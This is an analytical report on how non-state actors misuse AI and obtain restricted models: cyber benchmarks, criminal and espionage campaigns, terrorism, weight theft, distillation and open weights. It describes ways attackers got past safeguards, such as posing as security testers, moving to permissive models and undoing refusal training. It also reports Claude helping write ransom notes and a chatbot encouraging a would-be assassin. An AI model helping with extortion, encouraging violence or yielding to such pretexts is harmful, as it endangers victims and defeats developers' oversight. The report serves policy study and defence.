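A model's cyber time horizon is the length of the cyber tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, AISI's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than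 either trend predicted.

The estimates depend on fairly little data. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completes all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It also limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text they process) per task to keep results comparable. On the ranges it allows up to 100 million, and models were still improving when they reached that limit. An attacker who can pay for more tokens may therefore get more out of a model than the time horizons suggest.

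AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route to a takeover, so the models had to find routes that its builders didn't know about. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which makes a true success rate below about 70% unlikely. The median run took around 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

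Results on real products are less one-sided. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models look for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra did worse on medium challenges (30%) than on hard ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model will find difficult.

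Zero Energy tests something close to OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, then classified it as Critical in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy every time, is one level lower.

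### What a test range lacks

In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to the network. The network has no security staff and little of the software that real companies use to detect intruders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger security, but The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that it had no human defence team either.

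Many attacks end when the attacker is caught. A model looking for a flaw in a program on its own computer can take fifty attempts and still succeed, but on a monitored network the first failed attempt may bring someone to investigate. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, therefore warned against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. He added that it gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

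But many organisations have no capable security team, and Haigh also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Speed may also partly make up for being easy to detect. The FBI says that ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off sensors, but works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a live platform with its own defences.

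The results are also limited because AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. They show what an attacker could do after stealing such a model or getting round its safeguards, rather than what a criminal could do with an ordinary account. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, but there is not yet a good public measurement of how these models perform against defenders who respond to an attack.

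### Criminals, spies and the groups in between

Two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025 show how attackers used much weaker models. In one, described in the company's August threat intelligence report, one or more criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. They threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude helped to break in and chose which data to take. It also partly automated the extortion by studying the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand and by writing the ransom notes.

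In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with humans making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The operators got past the safeguards by pretending to work for a security company doing defensive tests. The model's output sometimes included false findings, such as passwords that did not work or public information presented as secret. People had to check these findings, which limited how much of the work the group could automate.

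The attackers' actions look very similar in the two campaigns, but their aims differed. Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the second, but published little that would let outsiders check this. A developer can see what its customers type, but can rarely tell from a prompt who they work for. Motive isn't a reliable sign of state involvement either, because North Korea's state hackers steal money, and a state group could send a ransom note to make spying look like crime.

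"State-sponsored" is a vague term. It can describe intelligence officers, who are state actors, or state proxies, such as private contractors and gangs that the authorities tolerate as long as they attack foreigners. The difference matters for the argument about cooperation, because a government can help arrest a gang it does not control but is unlikely to help expose its own contractors. In his reply to Chan, Qi Haotian accordingly lists the difficulty of attribution among the reasons AI misuse is dangerous.

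The AI hacking tool ARTEX has made the problem worse because everyone can use it. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the four cases below.

| Attacker | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean gang (seven arrests) | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, mostly with ARTEX |
| Chinese-speaking attacker, otherwise unidentified | Three South Korean banks | Data on about 67,000 people exposed |
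| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group according to the security company CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 compromised |
| Storm-0940, identified by Microsoft | More than 2,250 customers of a software supplier | At least 162 compromised |

The gang fits the argument for cooperation well, but the attacker in the second row is harder to place, because speaking Chinese doesn't show whether someone is a thief, a contractor or a spy. Even where Microsoft names a group, descriptions of it vary. iAfrica calls Storm-0940 "China-aligned", while Greig writes that Microsoft blamed "Chinese state-backed actors" for the same attack. A government could be sympathetic to a China-aligned group without having any connection to it.

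The figures also show how AI may increase expected harm even when no single attempt is very likely to work. Storm-0940 is known to have got into about 7% of the systems it tried, and Vapor Panda into fewer than 5%. Both rates are minimums, because some victims may not yet know they were breached. Low rates matter less when software makes the attempts, because an attacker who tries 2,250 targets can get into many of them with a small chance at each.

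It is harder to say how much uplift unskilled people get. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. But at least two of the four cases involve groups that analysts treat as professional spies, and nobody has published what the South Korean suspects could have done without the program. Researchers have found more than 1,600 publicly reachable ARTEX control panels, though some may have legitimate users. The tool's popularity shows that attackers find it useful, but it doesn't measure how much uplift they get.

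The FBI also found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to cheap Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash models, which rarely refused requests described as security testing. The criminals carrying out attacks in late 2026 were therefore mostly not using models comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra.

So far the harm has mostly been stolen money and data, with some interrupted services. Engadget mentions a hack that took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. An attack that shuts down a power grid would be much more severe. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC thinks AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure are likely in the next two years, and that Russia, China or other hostile states will probably carry them out. If so, the worst cyberattacks are a reason for talks about how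 states themselves behave, and cooperation against non-state actors would leave most of that danger in place.

### Chatbots in terrorist plots

AI has played a smaller part in physical attacks. Police in Las Vegas said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to US investigators, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had also used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives. Kempkey and colleagues cite a survey of such cases from 2025, which also includes the truck attack in New Orleans. They found limited evidence that AI made any of these attacks more effective than older methods would have.

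In September 2025, the terrorism researcher David Wells described terrorists' use of generative AI as mostly improvised and experimental. He knew of no public case in which it had given them an ability that would have been hard to get elsewhere. In its 2024 data on terrorism, the EU's police agency, Europol, counted 22 arson attacks, for which a frontier model is of little use, as well as 11 bombings, 8 stabbings and 6 shootings.

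Refusals by chatbots might be one reason for the small effect, but early chatbots refused inconsistently. In the summer of 2023, researchers put questions to five chatbot services 2,250 times. The chatbots gave relevant answers to 30% of questions about planning attacks. Across all topics, they gave relevant answers to 49% of plain requests and 50% of requests that included commands meant to defeat the safeguards. Developers have changed their safeguards a great deal since then, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But they suggest that useful answers were available for some time without any wave of sophisticated attacks.

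The known cases are not a fair sample, however. Investigators learn that an attacker used a chatbot when they search his devices after he dies or is arrested, so plotters who escape notice are missing. And as chatbots replace search engines, more attackers will have used one because more people have. We therefore can't tell from the number of such cases whether AI is causing attacks.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that AI keeps a plot more secret than a human mentor would. That is true of a model running on the plotter's own computer, but a commercial chatbot is less private, because the company may keep the conversation, scan it for signs of violence and give it to the police. Whether AI increases the number of attempts may therefore depend partly on which kind of model plotters prefer, and for now many seem to use well-known commercial chatbots.

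### Propaganda, recruitment and encouragement

Terrorist groups have found it easier to use AI for propaganda than for attacks. Europol's report for 2025 found that extremists were using it to produce propaganda and hate speech. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that supporters of Islamic State had begun publishing news bulletins with AI-generated presenters after the attack on a Moscow concert hall that March. Such videos used to require a studio, or at least a presenter willing to show their face. AI also makes it easy to translate a message into dozens of languages or write a different version for each reader.

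More propaganda does not necessarily bring more recruits. Supporters of these groups never had much trouble producing it, and the average potential recruit could already find more than he could watch. Chan worries about fabricated news and chatbots that spread rumours on social media. Qi thinks fakes do limited harm in isolation but become destabilising as part of a coordinated campaign in an already fragile society. Such a campaign takes staff and persistence, and states and their proxies have more of both than lone extremists do.

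AI may encourage violence more through conversations with individuals than through material broadcast to many people. On Christmas Day 2021, a 19-year-old named Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A court later heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion, which responded encouragingly when he told it he was an assassin. The chatbot gave him no significant technical help. If it contributed anything, it strengthened his resolve, which would increase the number of attempts but not their chance of success. Chail was mentally ill, so his case isn't evidence that a chatbot would push an ordinary user towards violence.

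### Drones and skills from war zones

Drones are the clearest case of a new military technology spreading to non-state actors. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023 alone, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Attacks had already increased before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly attack drones, so the war in Ukraine may not explain the rise. The researchers stress that human skill, not AI knowledge, has spread so far. The cartels' pilots learned to fly by practising, or from someone who had practised, much as a laboratory worker acquires tacit knowledge.

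States sometimes share these skills deliberately. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. According to the same reporting, this help played only a modest role, and the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

AI could become more important as drones need less human control. By 2025 some Ukrainian units had software that let one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike among themselves. Nobody has yet observed a swarm select and attack targets without any human input. If the existing technology reached terrorists by the same routes as piloting skills, attacks could become more severe as well as more frequent. Kempkey and colleagues raise a particular concern that swarms could deliver chemical or biological agents. This would ease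 the delivery problem that Aum's sprayers failed to solve, though a group would still need to obtain an effective agent.

The researchers mostly rate their three routes to catastrophic terrorism as less likely in the near term than in the long term. They use the British intelligence scale, on which "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "likely" 55% to 75%.

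| Route | More attempts | Higher chance of success | Greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from war zones | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The only route rated "likely" in the table is the one in which people learn to fight in war zones, and AI has so far contributed less to it than to any other. AI may later spread from war zones in the same way, but Kempkey and colleagues have not yet seen this happen.

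AI's effect on coordination between armed groups is the least certain. AI might let a state or group manage the communication and logistics of a network of armed groups like Iran's with far fewer people. It could also help find partners for a joint attack. But distrust and rivalry have always been the main obstacles to such alliances, and there is no known case of AI enabling cooperation between groups that could not have cooperated before.

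The researchers acknowledge that they could be badly wrong about biological weapons, where the evidence has been changing fastest. But AI seems unlikely to cause a sudden jump in deaths from bombings, shootings and drone attacks as long as someone still has to obtain the weapons and use them.

### Do attackers or defenders gain first?

A model that finds security flaws is equally useful to the people who want to fix them. According to AISI, defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Defenders also have some advantages over attackers because they can examine their own source code, test their systems openly and ask a developer for early access to a model. A company could run something like the Zero Energy test on its own network for a few hundred dollars, much less than it would cost to hire a team of professional testers.

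After finding a flaw, however, defenders still have to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. An attacker needs only one machine that they missed. A published fix can even help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was.

Much depends on whether defenders can fix their systems before attackers get a powerful AI model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders get such a model six months before criminals get an equally capable one. A bank that repairs its systems in one month finishes five months before the criminals get theirs. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment is exposed for eighteen months. A longer head start for defenders would help both, but the hospital would need two years to avoid this exposure.

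The NCSC's evidence suggests that many organisations, like the hospital, are still vulnerable to familiar methods, so attackers do not need new ones. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing (messages that trick people into giving access) and the misuse of valid accounts. Some systems in the energy sector are so old that they were not designed to connect to the internet. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) accordingly predicts that AI will make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

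Governments are trying to speed up cyber defence. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update or monitor. In the United States, the FBI began a 90-day campaign in December 2026 to help organisations withstand fast AI-powered intrusions (Otto, 2026, *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*). The campaign is long enough to warn people and change some settings, but unlikely to be long enough for a power company to replace its control system.

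The balance between attack and defence is even less certain for physical attacks. Kempkey and colleagues note that in Ukraine, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in massed armoured assaults, which arguably favours the defender. But that advantage belongs to an army with prepared positions and thousands of its own drones, and a police station in rural Mexico has neither.

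The most likely near-term effect of AI on cyberattacks is that well-funded organisations become harder to attack and criminals turn to those that can't keep up. Paying for new equipment and security staff at a small hospital would protect it whether the attacker was a gang, a spy or a state proxy, and nobody would first have to work out which.

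## How could a non-state actor get a capability that developers try to withhold?

A version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off took over AISI's hardest test network, but ordinary customers can't buy that version. An attacker who wants such a capability and can't download it could get round the safeguards on an ordinary account, steal the model's weights, train a copy on the model's answers, train their own model, or find a state willing to supply one. These routes cost anywhere from a monthly subscription to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a defence against one often doesn't protect against the others.

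### Ordinary accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included criminals, political activists, spyware sellers and suspected state groups. Some hid their location or the purpose of their work. Others bought access from resellers that run many accounts under false names, or used stolen keys, which are codes that let a program use a paid account. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen in an earlier break-in.

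Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of distillation. Some misuse may have gone undetected, but the attackers it caught used weaker models.

Two biology cases show that a developer can restrict its own models but can't stop users from turning to a competitor's. In the first, a researcher outside the United States wanted help with experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, blocked such work on its stronger models. The researcher used its weakest models for several weeks instead, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. In the second, a platform serving dozens of life scientists sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Everyone's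 safety therefore depends on the least careful developer, which is known as a weakest-link problem.

Classifiers also have trouble with requests that have both good and bad uses. Two other researchers redesigned toxins largely unhindered, because Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was expert work on new compounds with plausible medical uses. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biology abilities only to vetted users. Vetting would shut out most people with a stolen credit card, but it would also make the vetted organisations and their staff the obvious route to those abilities.

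### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 companies, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using the model without authorization since the day of the announcement.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how the group reportedly got access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where the model was located, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

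Most accounts of the incident rely on the Bloomberg story, which was based on one unnamed person and some documents. But Bloomberg also had screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). A bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), adds that the company reports having revoked the access, which implies that outsiders had it. We can therefore be fairly confident that outsiders got in. We can be less confident that they never used the model for cyberattacks, because that claim comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

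David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said China must have got in, but this was a guess.

The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found out. A developer cannot do that to someone who has copied the weights.

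### Stealing the weights

A non-state actor could steal a model's weights and run them without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. The thief can rent the computers, and running a model costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the standard guide to preventing such thefts. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and lists 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights. These include password theft, bribery, planting a job candidate and an armed break-in.

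RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each class. A developer at a given level should be able to stop attackers of the corresponding class and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Login checks beyond a password, regular software updates |
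| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or with no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
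| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. Copying the model would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

SL3 matters most for non-state actors, and it differs from SL2 mainly because it adds protection against insiders. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak seems to have required hacking. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed a customer's employee.

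RAND estimates how feasible each method is for a single operation, but a developer has to stop every operation. If 20 gangs each had an independent 5% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The thief could then sell copies or post the weights online, so one success may be enough for others to get the model, including a lone attacker who could never break into an AI company.

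It is hard to tell how well protected the leading developers are. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that companies don't publicly state which of RAND's security levels they meet. Anthropic came fairly close to doing so in May 2025, when it introduced Claude Opus 4 with protections aimed at criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from their scope. On paper, this resembles SL3 without protection against some insiders, but the description is the company's own.

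No developer appears to claim SL5, which RAND described in 2024 as "currently not possible". In 2026 a group of researchers was still working out what SL5 would require and published a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead researcher, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and about what weaker attackers can do. They disagreed widely about what states can do. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A developer can therefore judge how well its security would hold against a gang better than against an intelligence agency.

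But RAND based its classes on what each type of attacker could do in 2024. Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable, and the spread of ARTEX suggests he is right. A gang with good AI agents may soon be as capable as attackers in the next class up. If so, a company whose defences were built to stop the gangs of 2024 would be less protected than it expects.

### Copying a model through its answers

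Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one, the "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The student's developer sends the teacher a very large number of questions or tasks, records the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object to others doing so without permission.

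Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven labs in China, but none of the campaigns targeted Mythos.

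OpenAI made a similar complaint in February, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's allegations against Moonshot on 30 September.

Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and was carried out "likely with Chinese government awareness".

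The accusers are commercial rivals and a rival government, and outsiders can't check most of their evidence. The agencies' advisory also contains at least one error. It says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had copied GPT-5 and other models to train two of its own, including R1. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 wasn't released until August. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The same article reports the best independent evidence, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Reuters found that Chinese companies and universities widely use American models to produce training data. This supports the claim that the practice is common, but it doesn't support every accusation of fraud.

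Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has a commercial reason to say so, but there are also good technical reasons to expect it. Classifiers and account monitoring are separate systems that run on the developer's machines, so a new model trained on the original's answers gets neither. The original is itself trained to refuse harmful requests, but refusals appear in its answers only when someone makes such a request. A company collecting millions of solutions to programming problems will record few refusals and has good reason to discard them as useless training data, so the new model gets few or no examples of when to refuse.

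The student's developer can add safeguards, so an unsafe copy is likely but not inevitable. The teacher's refusals also limit what distillation can copy. If the teacher never explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the student can't learn this from its answers. General skills transfer more easily, and some are dangerous if misused. Distillation is therefore probably a bigger concern for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a model that has learned to write and repair complex software has learned much of what it needs to break into it. I know of no published test that has measured the difference.

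Collecting the answers costs relatively little. If each of 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, the bill would be $240,000, which a successful gang could afford. But the student must already be a capable model, or the company has to train one, which takes chips and specialists. The Straits Times notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

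Developers look for signs of distillation, such as thousands of near-identical requests from accounts that share a payment method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share what they find (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). These measures do not help much when a company buys records of other people's conversations with the model, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as hard to stop.

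A terrorist group is unlikely to run a distillation operation itself, and more likely to use a distilled model that a company has released.

### Training a model of one's own

RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models from 2023. Aum Shinrikyo might have struggled to pay for either, but the price of matching a given model falls every year because chips do more calculations per dollar and researchers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer calculations. These improvements multiply, so if chips do 1.4 times as many calculations per dollar after a year and methods become 2.2 times as efficient, the cost falls to about a third.

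Suppose that a model costs $100 million to train today and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it is

cost = $100 million ÷ rᵗ

The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 to reach $100,000. If it falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r) years, which is about 6.3 years for a threefold annual fall and 3.9 years for a sixfold one.

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
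|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |
| 6 | $137,000 | $2,100 |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, a thousandfold fall, or about ten halvings, would take between just over four years and almost twelve. Cheaper chips would lower the cost further. But they measured how well models predict text. The computation needed for a dangerous skill may fall faster or slower, and past rates may not continue.

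Besides the final training run, a developer pays for data, staff and many failed experiments. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for one of its models is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Someone starting from nothing with $100,000 would need know-how as well as computing time.

Know-how can leak, though, and it is harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation can pass on some of it. Limits on outgoing data would not stop a departing employee from taking a valuable training method in his head.

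In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium and argue that governments should track where the high-end ones are. This should work well against a $100 million training run, since few buyers need that many chips. It would work much less well against a $100,000 run, because at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that sum pays for about 70 chips for a month, which is an unremarkable order from a start-up or a university. Chip tracking would therefore only delay non-state actors, and the length of the delay depends on the same uncertain rates.

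### Why the leaders meet a new danger first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that falling costs help large developers as well as small groups. Greater efficiency lets more people afford a model as good as today's best (the access effect), and it lets everyone get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The companies with the largest budgets use the performance effect to advance the frontier, so they tend to discover a new ability, including a dangerous one, well before anyone else can afford it.

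For example, suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on a model and a criminal group has $100,000. The cost must fall by a factor of 10,000 before the group can train an equivalent. This takes 8.4 years if the cost falls threefold each year and 5.1 years if it falls sixfold. During those years the company can test what the model makes possible, governments can prepare, and defenders can use the model themselves. By the end, the company will have a much better model, but that doesn't necessarily protect anyone, because a pathogen made with the old model would be just as deadly.

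The argument is convincing for training costs, but the other routes can remove the delay. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview did so less than a day after its announcement, and MiniMax turned to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours. Leading companies may also fail to recognise a danger they are the first to encounter, since they only find the abilities they test for. Faster progress in efficiency both shortens the delay and brings new dangers sooner.

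Even so, the argument gives governments a reason to concentrate on a few companies, because the first evidence of a new danger will probably appear there. How much warning governments get depends on whether those companies look for that evidence, share it and keep the model from leaking.

### Supply by a state

A state could also give the capability to a non-state actor that serves as its proxy. The state might train a model itself, take one from a company under its control, or steal the weights in an operation that only security levels SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. In return, it would expect loyalty more than money.

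The main obstacle to getting a model from a state sponsor is the sponsor's own interest. A government that hands over a copy of the weights can't take it back, and the group may lose it, sell it or one day use it against its sponsor. Letting the group use the model on the government's own machines avoids this, but creates records that could make the sponsor's role harder to deny. Governments have accepted comparable risks with drones and missiles, but a group eventually runs out of those, while it can keep using a copied model.

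No state is publicly known to have given a proxy a frontier model that developers were withholding. Anthropic did find people with apparent state connections using commercial accounts. A group that it links to the Russian espionage operation Midnight Blizzard used Claude against more than 20 organisations. A small freelance team used Claude to develop weapons software whose demonstration target was in eastern Ukraine. The team claimed that Russia's defence ministry funded it, but Anthropic couldn't verify this and did not consider the team a state entity.

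These people would presumably have needed Claude less if their sponsors could have given them a better model. But Anthropic sees only the work that people bring to Claude, and a group with access to a secret state model would have good reason to use that model for its most sensitive work.

### Which routes suit which attackers

A lone attacker is mostly limited to ordinary accounts and whatever others have released or leaked. He can buy access through a subscription or a reseller, but he can't run a distillation campaign or break into a well-defended company. Good safeguards should therefore stop many lone attackers, unless a comparable model without safeguards is available. The exception is a lone insider, such as an employee or contractor with a grudge, who may already be past most of the defences.

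A gang can also buy stolen keys, bribe an insider and try to steal weights, so SL3 matters most against this kind of attacker. But gangs want profit, and the South Korean gang reportedly managed mostly with ARTEX. Such a gang has little reason to spend heavily on stealing a frontier model unless it plans to sell copies or demand a ransom from the developer. It has even less reason to train its own model while it can use someone else's for a few dollars.

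A state proxy can use all the gang's methods and may be able to ask its sponsor for whatever those methods don't provide. Even if developers refused its requests, banned its accounts and reached SL3, it might still obtain a model that its sponsor had built or stolen. Only the sponsor can prevent that transfer, so cooperation against proxies has to include limits on what governments give them.

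## Can access be limited when powerful models are free to download?

Several companies publish their models, so a criminal who wants a capable one without a developer watching often doesn't need to steal or distil it. The attackers who used ARTEX in 2026 mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, and DeepSeek, their favourite supplier, lets anyone download its weights. OpenAI can vet its customers and guard its own weights, but neither step stops a gang that can download a model nearly as good.

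### What a developer gives up

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If a model turns out to be dangerous, a company that sells access to it can withdraw it within hours, but a company that has published the weights can delete only its own copy.

When people run a model on their own computers, the developer also can't see what they ask or how many of them there are, and it can't screen their requests with classifiers or ban their accounts.

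The remaining safeguards are trained into the model's weights, which the user now holds and can change. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which people unknowingly damaged a model's safeguards by training it further for harmless purposes.

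Users may not need to modify an open-weight model to get help with dangerous tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. CAISI used only prompts and didn't change the model's weights, so a determined user could get at least this much help from it.

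Licences don't do much to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits. Someone planning a mass killing is even less likely to comply with a licence.

Running a powerful model still costs money, even if the download is free. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per weight, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, running the model costs about $40 an hour. A lone attacker can't run Kimi K3 on a laptop, but could rent enough chips to run it for a few hours.

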